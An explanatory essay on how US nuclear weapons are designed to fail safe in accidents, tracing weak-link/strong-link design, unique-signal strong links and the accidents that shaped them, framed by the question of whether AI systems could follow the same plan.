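# Strong Links and Weak Links: How Nuclear Weapons Are Designed to Fail Safe in Fires and Crashes, and Whether AI Systems Could Be

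## What a nuclear weapon must do in an accident

Since the 1970s, designers of United States nuclear weapons have followed the rule that an accident severe enough to break a weapon's safety devices must first break something the weapon cannot detonate without. For example, the weapon contains a capacitor, which stores the electrical charge that fires the detonators, and a rugged switch that keeps electricity out of the firing circuit. Engineers make the capacitor from materials that melt at a relatively low temperature and, where they can, place it beside the switch so that both heat up together. In a fire of spilled jet fuel, the capacitor melts before the switch fails. If the fire later ruins the switch too, stray current can enter the circuit but cannot charge the melted capacitor.

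In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, Plummer and Greenwood (1998) give this example, calling the capacitor a weak link and the switch a strong link. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012) illustrates the idea by asking which melts faster in a fire, a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar. All three wrote at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, which supplies the arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems of American weapons. If an AI system built on the same plan were damaged or tampered with, it would lose its dangerous abilities before its safeguards. Whether anyone could build such a system depends partly on what made the plan possible for weapons.

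In general terms, a modern weapon has a core of nuclear material, called the pit, inside a shell of chemical high explosive. Electrical detonators set off the explosive, the explosion compresses the pit, and the nuclear reaction follows. The detonators need a strong pulse of electricity, which batteries supply through the firing circuit. If any one of the nuclear material, the explosive or the pulse is missing, the weapon cannot detonate as designed.

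Conventional bombs are usually made safe by a gap in the chain of explosives, while nuclear weapons have mostly relied on a gap in the electrical supply. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) compares the two methods to plumbing, where one leaves two lengths of pipe unconnected until water is needed and the other puts a closed valve in a finished line. He traces the difference to the decision to fire the explosive electrically, made during the war at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear bombs. Stevens spent his career on weapon safety at Sandia, and his internal history became public when the National Security Archive (2022) obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

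### From separate capsules to sealed weapons

The earliest weapons had a simpler protection because, most of the time, a civilian agent of the Atomic Energy Commission kept their nuclear material separately in a removable capsule. The crew put the capsule into the bomb only when preparing for a strike, usually in the bomb bay after takeoff. Without it, the bomb was a case holding high explosive and a little natural uranium. It could burn or blow up and kill anyone nearby, but without a nuclear detonation or significant contamination. Plummer and Greenwood note that when a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the separate capsule ruled out a nuclear detonation.

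Bombs of the early 1950s ran on wet-cell batteries that held their charge for less than a month, and crews also left these out until they prepared the weapon for a mission. Stevens describes the control that the capsule gave as "absolute, not probabilistic", except against deliberate unauthorized action.

This protection weakened in steps. Some later designs carried the capsule inside the bomb, on a mechanism that could drive it into the pit during flight. Keeping the capsule out of the pit was still very safe, though no longer absolutely so, and the margin shrank as the military asked for higher yields and designers put more nuclear material into the pit. Then Los Alamos devised the sealed pit, in which all the nuclear material is permanently enclosed within the explosive at the factory. Stevens dates production of the first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for an Air Force air-defence missile,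 to January 1957.

Sealed weapons used scarce nuclear material more efficiently and needed less maintenance. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, adds that the sealed design protected the material from its surroundings. Crews also no longer had to insert a capsule in mid-air, which Wolfgang calls dangerous and fallible. Ballistic missiles needed sealed warheads because nobody can insert a capsule after launch. The underlying fear was of a surprise attack, which might leave no time to assemble a weapon.

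In the same years, Sandia developed thermal batteries, which stay inert until an electrical pulse heats the dry chemicals inside them and can sit on a shelf indefinitely. Engineers called weapons with such batteries "wooden bombs", because in principle a crew could store one with no more care than a piece of wood. A sealed wooden bomb therefore contained everything it needed to detonate throughout its time in the stockpile. Many went onto aircraft and missiles on high alert.

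A bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion in an accident if its nuclear capsule is in another building. After 1957, a weapon's safety in an accident depended instead on the probability that a switch would close, and on whether anyone could estimate that probability.

### Always and never

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason.

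The demands conflict. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier around the firing parts would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless. The first generation of designers cared mainly about "always". In the 1940s the United States had nuclear material for only a few bombs, and Los Alamos wanted fewer than one in fifty thousand to fall short of full yield. Designers made up for poor parts, such as clock timers from household ovens and tail-warning radars from bombers, by using duplicates, down to a second bridgewire in each detonator. By the early 1950s, with more material expected, a joint committee relaxed the goal to about one failure in a hundred. Duplication helps ensure that the intended current arrives, but it does nothing to keep other current out, and an extra path may carry an unintended signal too.

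Unlike reliability, which is about parts doing their job, safety is about what happens when they stop. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction and adds that weapon safety depends mostly on passive features, which work during an accident without any action by a person or powered system.

The rules settle the conflict by dividing the conditions a weapon may meet into two classes. A normal environment is one that planners expect in storage, transport or wartime use, and the weapon must stay fully reliable through it. The department's examples include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, missile-launch acceleration of ten times gravity, and a two-inch drop of the shipping container. An abnormal environment is one in which nobody expects the weapon to keep its full reliability, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or a hit by a bullet.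 The weapon must stay safe even if it no longer works. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, put these definitions in a letter of March 1968, along with numerical limits, including a limit of one in a million on the probability of a nuclear detonation in an accident.

So in an abnormal environment, a weapon no longer has to meet the "always" requirement, but it must still meet the "never" requirement. That makes it acceptable for a weak link to disable the weapon once a fire or crash exceeds the limits of normal environments. Within those limits the weak link has to survive, because no military customer would want a part that disables the weapon under ordinary handling.

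The 1972 Sandia Laboratories working paper *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* lists fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments as abnormal environments, but acknowledges that accident conditions are difficult to define precisely. Checking a weapon against each condition separately would take a great deal of analysis and testing, so the paper proposes making safety depend on fewer parts of the weapon and designing those parts to respond predictably even in an unpredictable accident.

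### Three ways an accident can end

The worst outcome of an accident is a nuclear detonation. American safety rules define this as any sudden release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of exploding TNT. This threshold is far below the yield of a working weapon, so a detonation that fizzled would still count.

The second outcome is an ordinary explosion or fire that scatters plutonium. Heat or impact can set off the high explosive, which turns the plutonium into fine oxide particles that can cause cancer if people downwind inhale them. This was rarely possible with capsule weapons, because the bomb case usually had no capsule in it. Sealing the pit inside the explosive made scattering a constant risk, and two bomber crashes in the 1960s, in Spain and Greenland, spread plutonium widely.

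The third outcome is a dud, a weapon that can no longer produce a nuclear detonation. A dud is a failure in war, but it is what the designer hopes for in an accident, and a weak link is designed to produce one. A dud can still do harm. A melted capacitor does not stop the surrounding explosive from burning or going off, so the second outcome remains possible even when the first no longer is. Between 1950 and 1980 the United States counted 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons. Some scattered material, but none produced even a partial nuclear detonation.

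A property called one-point safety keeps a chemical explosion from becoming a nuclear one. In normal use, the detonators make the explosive squeeze the pit evenly. A bullet or a hot spot is likely to set off the explosive at a single place, and the lopsided blast should break the pit apart without compressing it enough for a nuclear explosion. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion that begins at one point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit.

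Los Alamos later calculated that some early bombs, once assembled, had a far higher chance of nuclear yield from a one-point explosion than today's rules allow. For some designs of the mid-1950s, the laboratory filled the pit with inert material that the crew could remove only in the bomb bay after takeoff. More generally, designers made the nuclear design itself one-point safe, which they needed nuclear tests to confirm. Peter Goetz, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes one such test from Operation Plumbbob, the Nevada series of 1957. A plutonium device at the bottom of a 485-foot shaft gave a yield of 55 tons of TNT, considerably more than its designers expected and more than 25,000 times the present limit. Stevens recalls that unfavourable results from the same series led to the cancellation of a warhead planned for the first American ballistic missiles.

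One-point safety also rests on the assumption that an accident will set off the explosive in only one place. Specialists agreed that the chance of it going off in two or more places at once was small enough to disregard, though Stevens notes that it is not zero. Donnell reported in 2011 that there was still no design requirement covering unintended initiation at several points in an abnormal environment. Designers only had to evaluate the possibility and its consequences.

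### The four principles

If a weapon is one-point safe, the main remaining danger is that electricity from an unintended source, such as a damaged battery, a crossed wire or lightning, fires its detonators together, as they were designed to fire. The 1972 working paper therefore bases nuclear safety on isolating the detonators from every source of electrical energy that might set them off early. Sandia's method for doing this, later called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), has four principles.

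- Isolation: a barrier encloses the parts needed for a detonation, in a volume called the exclusion region, and keeps out electrical energy that could fire them.
- Incompatibility: the strong links, which are the switches in that barrier, open a path only on a specific signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- Inoperability: at least one part essential to detonation, the weak link, fails irreversibly under less stress than it takes to defeat the strong links or the barrier.
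- Independence: a weapon has two strong links that work differently and answer to different signals, so that a flaw in one should leave the other intact.

The Department of Defense lists isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence as equals. Wolfgang counts only the first three as principles and treats independence as a way to help carry them out. He ranks isolation first because incompatibility and inoperability both exist to support it. Incompatibility is needed because a barrier with no way through would make the weapon useless, and inoperability is needed because every real barrier fails at some temperature or load. Together they are meant to achieve what Donnell calls assured safety, in which energy that could fire the weapon stays isolated from the parts that would use it until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable.

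## The accidents and tests that discredited earlier safety devices

In the first sealed weapons, a ready/safe switch inside the bomb kept firing current away from the detonators by maintaining an air gap between electrical contacts. The crew operated the switch from a control box in the aircraft, and a small motor closed it. According to Plummer and Greenwood, most of these motors ran on the aircraft's 28-volt direct-current supply.

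Other switches, called environmental sensing devices, close only when they detect conditions the weapon should meet on its way to a target, such as the acceleration of a missile or the air pressure at a certain height. Sandia pressed for these devices on ballistic-missile warheads in the late 1950s, but the Army objected that one more switch would make the warheads less reliable.

Any 28-volt source will turn a 28-volt motor, whether or not the crew meant it to. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* lists some ways this could happen: a loose wire, a short circuit in the aircraft or the weapon, or a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. Sensing devices had a different weakness, since a barometer responds to any fall, intended or not.

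Sandia knew by the end of the 1950s that these safeguards were imperfect. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises a February 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, that described nuclear safety as "playing percentages". Carlson put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. He worried more about people, and the fixes under discussion included a lock on the control box and a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. Most accidents of the next decade involved aircraft that broke up or burned, and a lock on the control box would have made little difference in them.

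### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber was on airborne alert, a programme in which the Air Force kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell from the aircraft as it broke up somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. Five of the eight crew members survived.

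One bomb came down under its parachute and landed almost intact. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a once-classified safety review, written by R. N. Brodie at Sandia in 1987, that describes the sequence of events inside the bomb. The table compares that sequence with a deliberate drop.

| Step | In a deliberate drop | At Goldsboro |
|---|---|---|
| Ready/safe switch turns to "arm" | Crew send a 28-volt signal | No signal arrived, and the switch stayed at "safe" |
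| Arming pin leaves the generator that powers the bomb | Crew pull a lanyard | The twisting bomb bay pulled the pin |
| Generator starts | Bomb falls away and pulls out a cable | Same |
| Pressure switches close | Bomb descends | Same |
| Parachute opens, timer runs, batteries activate | Bomb continues to fall | Same |
| Crush switch sends the firing signal | Bomb hits the ground | Same |

Once the pin was out, the fall caused every later step. A bomb dropped by accident passes through the same air pressures, opens the same parachute and hits the ground in the same way as one released on purpose. Donnell gives this as the main lesson of Goldsboro, and it undermined the idea of treating the conditions of delivery as evidence of human intent. The pressure switches, the timer and the crush switch looked like separate protections on a diagram, but a single fall operated all of them. Engineers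 call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that a designer had counted as independent.

Parker Jones, who supervised a weapon safety division at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the accident in a memo dated 22 October 1969, titled *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*. He found serious errors in the account, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the danger had been real. By his count, the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his verdict that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". The memo became public in September 2013, after the journalist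 Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

A text reposted in the online discussion *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* disputes the claim that the bomb was one step from exploding, calling it unfounded. It argues that two crew members had to apply aircraft power through the control system, at a specific voltage and current and for a specific time, before the ready/safe switch could turn. This is consistent with Brodie's account of how the switch was meant to work, and the switch did stay at "safe". But the argument assumes that only the crew could supply the power, and that only power could move the switch.

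The other Goldsboro bomb is evidence against the assumption about power. Its parachute did not open, and it broke apart when it hit the ground. In February 1961 two Sandia engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, analysed the recovered parts and found that the impact had turned the switch's indicator drum to "armed". The impact had also damaged the switch contacts, which had to be intact for the weapon to detonate.

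Accounts differ on how close this second bomb came to detonating. trenchart.us' *Too Damn Close* quotes William Burr of the National Security Archive as saying that it could have detonated if the contacts had survived. The National Security Archive's own summary of the Sandia analysis is more cautious, and seems right. Without a parachute, the bomb's timer never started its high-voltage battery, so even a working switch would have had no firing energy to pass on. Accounts also differ on the conventional explosive, which Brodie says detonated on impact and the Pentagon's official account says did not. Neither dispute affects the finding that a hard enough blow could turn the switch to "armed" without any signal.

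According to Stevens, the Air Force first responded to Goldsboro by taking bombs of this type off deployment until it had installed a modification kit. Sandia had already designed the kit, which he says would have improved the bomb's response to the accident. The modification was partly meant to remove the lanyards, which had helped pull the pins. This eliminated one way the bomb could become armed, but it left in place a switch that 28 volts could operate.

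### Twenty-five switches

Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through equipment malfunction or human error. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, engineers speak of "30-some incidents" and add that it was fortunate the Goldsboro weapons did not have the same problem. The film's figure may cover a different period or use a looser definition. Switches were repeatedly armed by accident, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many were in service and how long crews flew with them.

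Stevens describes a 1962 case at an overseas base in which four Mark 28 bombs came off an aircraft that had been on alert with their high-voltage ready/safe switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, an engineer in Stevens's division, spent seven months finding out why. A loose nut inside one of the aircraft's junction boxes had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line, and the current had bypassed the crew's control box. The crew had done nothing wrong, the aircraft had not crashed, and the event did not count as an accident under the Pentagon's definitions.

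If one of those bombs had gone through the Goldsboro accident, the last open switch in Brodie's sequence would already have been closed. Nobody can say how likely that combination was, but the two events happened within about two years of each other.

### Fire on the runway

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing during an exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. The jet blast of the aircraft ahead, the icy surface and the bomber's own engine power combined to push it off the taxiway. Its landing gear grazed a concrete light base and then struck an electrical manhole box. The bomber caught fire, and parts of the weapons burned. Contamination stayed within the immediate area of the crash.

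Donnell counts Bunker Hill and Goldsboro among the most significant accidents of the decade because together they showed how many kinds of stress a weapon might face. A single accident can involve fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, and Donnell concludes that designers should expect these at the same time, or one after another in the worst possible order. For example, a switch that survives a fire in the laboratory may not work safely in one if a collision has already bent its housing.

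Few people at Sandia drew that conclusion in 1964. Stevens, who worked there at the time but did not take part in the investigation, remembers no particular concern in the weapon-development organisations about how their hardware behaved in accidents. Sandia sent a safety specialist to the site, and the hardware went back to an Atomic Energy Commission facility. Sandia did not set up a group to study how weapon parts behave in fires until four years later.

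### What Palomares and Thule changed

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain. Four of the eleven people on the two aircraft survived. Searchers found one weapon on land and recovered another from the sea on 7 April, after a long and very public effort. The conventional explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home for storage.

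Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the ice about seven miles from the runway at Thule Air Base in Greenland. The crash and fire destroyed all four of its weapons, and their explosive again spread plutonium. The clean-up took four months and removed about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris.

Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, so in that sense both were unplanned tests of one-point safety that the weapons passed. The accidents provide very little evidence about the ready/safe switches, because an electrical switch cannot stop an impact from setting off the explosive. They did show the consequences of scattering plutonium, which in both cases fell on an ally's territory.

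Donnell lists three decisions the Department of Defense made afterwards: to end airborne alert, to look for technology that would reduce the scattering of plutonium, and to set quantitative requirements for premature nuclear detonation. The search for that technology produced results late and slowly. The other two decisions need some qualification.

Weaver writes that airborne alert ended permanently the day after Thule. But according to Stevens, the Strategic Air Command had already cut it back after Palomares, because the flights were expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. The accidents helped end a programme that was already losing its military justification. Ending it reduced the number of weapons in the air, and so the number exposed to a crash, but did not change the design of the bombs.

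Before 1968, military specifications already contained a limit of one in a million, but they did not say whether it applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. Carl Walske at the Pentagon began discussing this ambiguity with Sandia engineers in 1967, before the crash at Thule, Greenland. His letter of March 1968 settled it by setting separate limits for normal operations and for accidents. The dates suggest that Palomares, rather than Thule, prompted the new limits, and that Thule, less than eight weeks before the letter, added urgency.

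Palomares also led the Air Force to form a committee under the physicist Edward Teller, which recommended considering a mechanical safety feature to further reduce the risk of a nuclear yield in an accident. The weapons laboratories then had to brief an Air Force study group on what they could offer. Preparing that briefing was on the agenda when Sandia's managers met in early 1968 for what Stevens believes was their first review of nuclear safety.

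### Why the fault trees failed

Walske's limits were only useful if someone could show that a weapon met them. Analysts usually tried to do this with a fault tree. They started with the unwanted event, here a nuclear detonation, and worked backwards to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They then assigned each failure a probability. If a detonation requires two independent failures, and each has a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of both is one in a million. Adding a few more required failures makes the probability extremely small. Stevens recalls contractors whose trees gave overall probabilities of one in ten billion or less, although no accident data could have supported such figures.

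The small numbers depended partly on assumptions about damaged hardware, two of which Plummer and Greenwood describe. Analysts assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and leave open circuits, through which no current could flow, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. On either assumption, a fire tended to make a weapon safer because it broke the paths that firing current would need.

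Neither assumption had a technical basis. A short to ground might not disable anything and could instead cause further damage elsewhere in the circuit, with unpredictable results. Melted boards could short to new places. Better probabilities could not solve this problem, because a fault tree contains only the connections the analyst knows about, usually from the circuit diagram, and a fire can create others. If the tree omits a path, the calculated risk does not include it. The models also dealt with one kind of environment at a time, although real accidents combine them.

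Nobody had chosen the solder for how it would fail. Plummer and Greenwood sum up the mistake as relying on charred insulation or melted solder to provide safety in an accident, when engineers should have designed the response themselves.

Sandia also tried to make the calculation exhaustive. In a project called HOTPOINT, engineers used a computer program to analyze the circuit of an imaginary electric stove. They chose a stove to avoid the secrecy rules that would have applied to a real weapon circuit, and gave it switching functions roughly like those of early nuclear weapons. Sandia's fastest scientific computer was not powerful enough for the task. Preliminary runs suggested far more potential failure paths than anyone could examine, even though the circuit's wiring was fully known and undamaged. Stevens says the result convinced him that safety could not rest on calculating everything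 that might go wrong.

Weaver points out that too few weapons had been in crashes and fires to support any statistical conclusion. Dozens of accidents without a nuclear detonation rule out a very high chance of one, but they cannot show whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### The burned boards

From 1969 to 1972, Sandia's safety engineers and materials specialists heated weapon components and measured the effects. They originally wanted to write a handbook that would tell designers how each material behaves in an accident, as ordinary engineering handbooks do for normal conditions. Stevens admits that this goal was naive. For the first two years they tested bare items, such as samples of the plastic coating on copper wire, and then complete parts, including printed circuit boards encased in protective plastic.

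Plastic insulation, which designers relied on to keep wires electrically separate, resists current when it is cool. When it is heated without oxygen, as it might be inside a sealed housing, it decomposes irreversibly, and the char that remains can conduct. By early 1972 the team had found that every plastic casing material it had tested would allow short circuits between neighbouring circuits over some range of temperature and time.

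Electrical faults could do similar damage without an outside fire. In one test, engineers passed a very high current through the ground circuit of an encased board. When they cut away the top layer of plastic, they found charring and splashes of metal that had made conductive paths between circuits. The board belonged to the W72, a warhead for the Walleye glide bomb. The warhead was just entering production, and about five units existed. Sandia asked the Atomic Energy Commission to stop production and recall them, then added fuses to cut off the current before it could cause this damage.

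The safety department also collected damaged hardware in a room known as the "burned board room", and took Sandia managers and visiting defence officials through it. According to Weaver, the exhibits showed circuit boards that had melted and shorted, and switches that impact or stray signals could force closed. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. The exhibits were persuasive in a way that a table of probabilities was not, because visitors could see that the damaged board no longer matched its diagram.

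The tests were strong evidence against the old assumptions. They showed that unsafe connections could form, though not how often a real accident would form the particular connections needed to fire a weapon. For Sandia's purposes, the unpredictability was enough, because nobody could rely on a circuit for safety without knowing what it would do once burned.

### Who proposed the new approach

Sandia's histories do not credit Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety to a single inventor. The most detailed account of its origin comes from Stevens, who managed the department that developed it. He says that some of his account rests on memory and is open to correction.

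Some of the ideas were older than the accidents at Palomares and Thule. In October 1961 the three weapons laboratories issued a joint safety statement, for which Del Olson of Sandia wrote six basic principles. He mentioned heat-sensitive fuse links as a way to isolate critical parts, and wrote that component failures should make a weapon safe rather than arm it. But his principles did not require designers to establish which part would fail first, and a fuse link offers little assurance if the fire can bridge the gap left when the link melts.

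In July 1966 Robert Peurifoy, a department manager at Sandia, began an almost year-long exchange of essays on nuclear safety with Carl Carlson. Peurifoy proposed that safety switches should respond only to a unique signal, a specific pattern, instead of plain 28-volt power. This idea later became the principle of incompatibility. Stevens credits Peurifoy with it, and Leon Smith, a Sandia director, endorsed it.

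Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore site, also pressed for more attention to safety. He complained in an internal report, *Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety*, that far more of the staff worked on assessing reliability than on safety. Sandia's management found the report too general and recalled it, keeping one copy on file, but Brumleve continued to campaign. In February 1968 Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, called the managers' review of nuclear safety, and Brumleve was the only ordinary staff member to attend.

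Howard then made nuclear safety a department, with Stevens in charge. Stan Spray led the division assigned to find a new design approach, and its small staff was essentially complete by January 1969. Stevens remembers the assignment as a kind of bet in which the group would either improve safety by orders of magnitude within about two years or go back to ordinary development work.

By mid-1969 Spray's division had the central idea, which it called "weak-link/strong-link, exclusion region". Sandia published it internally in spring 1970 and briefed the Department of Defense the same year. Weaver puts the shocking test results first and the new philosophy within two years of them. But Stevens's dates suggest that the concept came before the strongest results, because the work on encased circuit boards did not begin until 1971. The burned boards probably did more to persuade people that the new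 approach was necessary than to inspire it.

Spray's group gave up trying to predict how a whole weapon would behave in a fire, and made claims only about a few chosen parts. Stevens wanted to be able to put those parts on a table, tell sceptics how each would respond to heat or impact, and invite them to prove him wrong.

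## Strong links: the barrier and the signal that opens it

The parts Stevens wanted to put on the table included a barrier around the weapon's firing parts and the strong links that serve as the barrier's doors. With these in place, damage to the wiring outside the barrier should not affect safety, because the barrier stops stray current.

According to Plummer and Greenwood, the barrier must block every form of energy at any level that could produce a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit. The exclusion region inside the barrier holds the detonators and usually the capacitor that fires them, while the battery that charges the capacitor is outside it.

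A weapon behind an unbroken barrier could never fire, so the barrier needs a part, called a strong link, that can let energy through on demand. In its safe position, a strong link has to resist heat, impact and current like the rest of the barrier. When enabled, it gives firing energy an easy path inside.

### Inside a strong link

Plummer and Greenwood divide a strong link into four elements: a driver, a pattern discriminator, an energy control element and a status monitor.

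The driver consists of motors or solenoids (coils that push or pull a metal rod when current flows) that turn an electrical input into movement. It runs on plain direct or alternating current, so stray current from a damaged aircraft could move it, just as it could turn the motor of an old ready/safe switch. That movement connected the firing circuit in the old switch, but in a strong link it only operates the discriminator.

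The discriminator is a mechanical combination lock. It takes movements from two separate drivers and advances only if they arrive in one particular sequence, usually 24 movements long. Steel teeth inside the mechanism typically encode this sequence (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992, *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*). Each correct movement advances the mechanism one step, but a wrong one locks it, and in most designs no later input can advance or reset it.

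Once the mechanism has received the whole pattern, it moves the energy control element, the piece that lets energy through. Designers have used electrical contacts, small explosive pellets, magnetic buttons, and optical fibres or prisms as this element. The monitor shows whether the link is safe or enabled.

Strong links are mechanical because engineers can predict how machinery will behave in an accident. Marcus Craig, who managed strong-link work at Sandia, gives this reason in the 2013 Sandia Lab News article *Stronglinks*. A steel tooth can bend, break or melt, but it cannot turn into a different pattern of teeth, whereas a charred circuit can form connections that were not in its design.

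Software has a similar weakness. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, describes a type of proposal in which a computer would run 429 checks before passing on any part of the arming signal. The designers reasoned that random data would pass each check half the time, so the chance of passing all of them was about 7 in 10¹³⁰. But the computer recorded every result in the same bit of memory, so if damage left that bit stuck at "passed", all 429 checks would succeed.

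Machinery has its own drawbacks. The electrical strong link in the W76-1, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, has 250 pieces of 180 different kinds. Workers assemble strong links by hand, sometimes with tweezers and a microscope. Craig points out that every part added for safety is another part that could fail when the weapon has to work.

### Human intent and the flight path

A modern weapon usually has two strong links in series, so firing energy must get past both. Sandia's engineers had decided that no single device could meet the limit of one in a million, so they aimed for two that would each do much better than one in a thousand. Cooper says Sandia tries to keep the links independent by giving them different designers, operating principles and responses to accidents, although both still come from the same laboratory and factory.

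Originally, the intent link opened on a signal from a person, and the trajectory link opened on a signal generated by the weapon's flight. The trajectory link had the weakness that Goldsboro had exposed, because an accident can resemble a flight. Cooper lists some of the events that designers proposed as evidence of a real launch, such as a lanyard being pulled, a battery activating, wings deploying and a motor firing. Many of these events follow one another in a fixed order, so they are not independent evidence.

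Cooper analysed a missile design from outside Sandia that built its 24-part signal from only 16 checks, two of which had nothing to do with flight. Repeating the first two checks eight times would have produced the correct signal, and both took place before the missile flew.

By the early 1980s Sandia wanted "double intent", in which a person sends a separate signal to each link. The Pershing II missile was the first weapon to use a form of it. An interim method, developed for the B83 bomb, combined the human signal with the flight signal before either reached the trajectory link, so flight alone could no longer open that link. But both links then depended on human input from the same source, which Cooper believes compromised their independence.

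### How the designs changed

The published designs differ mainly in how they keep energy out when the link is safe. The dates below follow from Plummer and Greenwood's estimates of each generation's age.

| Design | Moving part | What blocks energy in the safe position | Why designers adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact links, about 1973 | Electrical contacts | An air gap in the circuit | To replace switches that plain 28-volt power could operate |
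| Detonator link, about 1983 | A small explosive pellet | A gap between the detonator and the main explosive | To protect against current that enters the detonator cables |
| Dual magnetic links, about 1983 | Ferrite (magnetic) buttons | Two parts of a transformer that do not couple | To stop high voltage from jumping across open contacts |

Contact links controlled the current that charged the firing capacitor. They were a great improvement on the ready/safe switch, but only for current that had to pass through them. The detonator cables began beyond the links, inside the firing set (the unit that produces the firing pulse), and ran to the explosive. If a crash exposed those cables, current could bypass both links and reach the detonators.

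Lawrence Livermore, the second American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, dealt with this by putting a strong link at the detonator. When the link is enabled, the detonator sets off a small explosive pellet, which sets off the main charge. When the link is in its safe position, the pellet is out of line, so a detonator that fires by accident cannot pass its explosion on. This brought back the gap in the explosive chain that conventional bombs rely on. Two types of weapon used both the detonator link and a contact link in the firing set, so that if an accident tore the firing set away, the detonator link still protected the explosive.

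Magnetic strong links have no electrical contacts. A transformer transfers energy between two coils through a magnetic core, and the links move ferrite buttons into or out of a gap in that core. Without the buttons, very little energy crosses, even in extreme conditions. The last weapon to enter the stockpile before 1998 had two of these links.

Using the same kind of coupling in both links made them less independent. Plummer and Greenwood say that the two strong links should ideally transfer energy in different ways and have separate weak links, but that limited space and other constraints sometimes prevent this. The W76-1, which went into production in 2006, has one electrical and one magnetic link. Space also limits what engineers can add to older weapons. By 1998, Sandia was developing a strong link made of microscopic silicon gears that would raise a tiny mirror to direct light into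 the exclusion region.

### A signal that accidents are unlikely to produce

Mueller and colleagues compare the signal that opens a strong link to a route through a maze. At each junction the traveller has two choices, and one wrong turn leads to a dead end with no way back. Engineers call each choice an event, label the two kinds A and B, and call the required order the pattern. An A might be a short pulse of 28-volt current and a B a long one. An accident can easily produce either, and designers don't try to prevent this but rely entirely on the order of the events.

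In the early 1970s engineers considered a simpler idea, which they called the "forbidden format". They would choose an unusual electrical waveform, publish it, and forbid anyone to use it in equipment associated with nuclear weapons. But they would then have had to check that no device in the weapon system, intact or damaged, could produce the waveform. They also could not find a waveform that no designer would ever want to use. If the signal is instead a pattern of separate events, a single mistake of this kind produces only one of them.

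The pattern is fixed and usually unclassified. It protects only against accidents, so it does not matter who knows it, but it does matter where copies of it exist. Mueller and colleagues want the operator's copy to be in a separate object, such as a memory plug or a tape cassette, that the operator connects only when the weapon is to be used. The teeth in the strong link also embody the pattern, but they can only test a signal, not send one. The wires and computers in between should carry one event at a time and hold no part of the pattern. If they do, engineers do not have to predict how they will behave in a fire, because they have no stored signal to release.

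To find hidden copies of the pattern, Mueller and colleagues suggest asking which components between the operator's console and the strong link would have to change if the pattern changed. Any such component contains information about the pattern. Crews cannot train with the real signal because some piece of equipment might retain it, so they use a deliberately poor pattern, such as ABB repeated eight times. Before a strong link leaves the factory, inspectors use an electrical test and an X-ray to confirm that it is in its safe position.

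Military requirements have forced two exceptions. In some bombs, an electronic memory, or buffer, holds the intent signal until the aircraft releases the weapon. This lets a crew that calls off an attack erase the signal and land with the strong link still safe. Because the weapon contains a copy of the signal during that period, the buffer needs the same scrutiny as other safety-critical parts.

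Crews also want confirmation that the buffer has received the right signal, and Cooper shows how this can undermine the single-try rule. If the weapon replies only "correct" or "incorrect", random inputs in a damaged system could keep arriving at the buffer until the reply was "correct", and a fault could then pass that one input on to the strong link. At a rough estimate of 20 milliseconds per try, the system could test about 130 million inputs in a month. Mueller and colleagues recommend sending the contents of the buffer back to the console instead, where the operator can check them against a separate copy.

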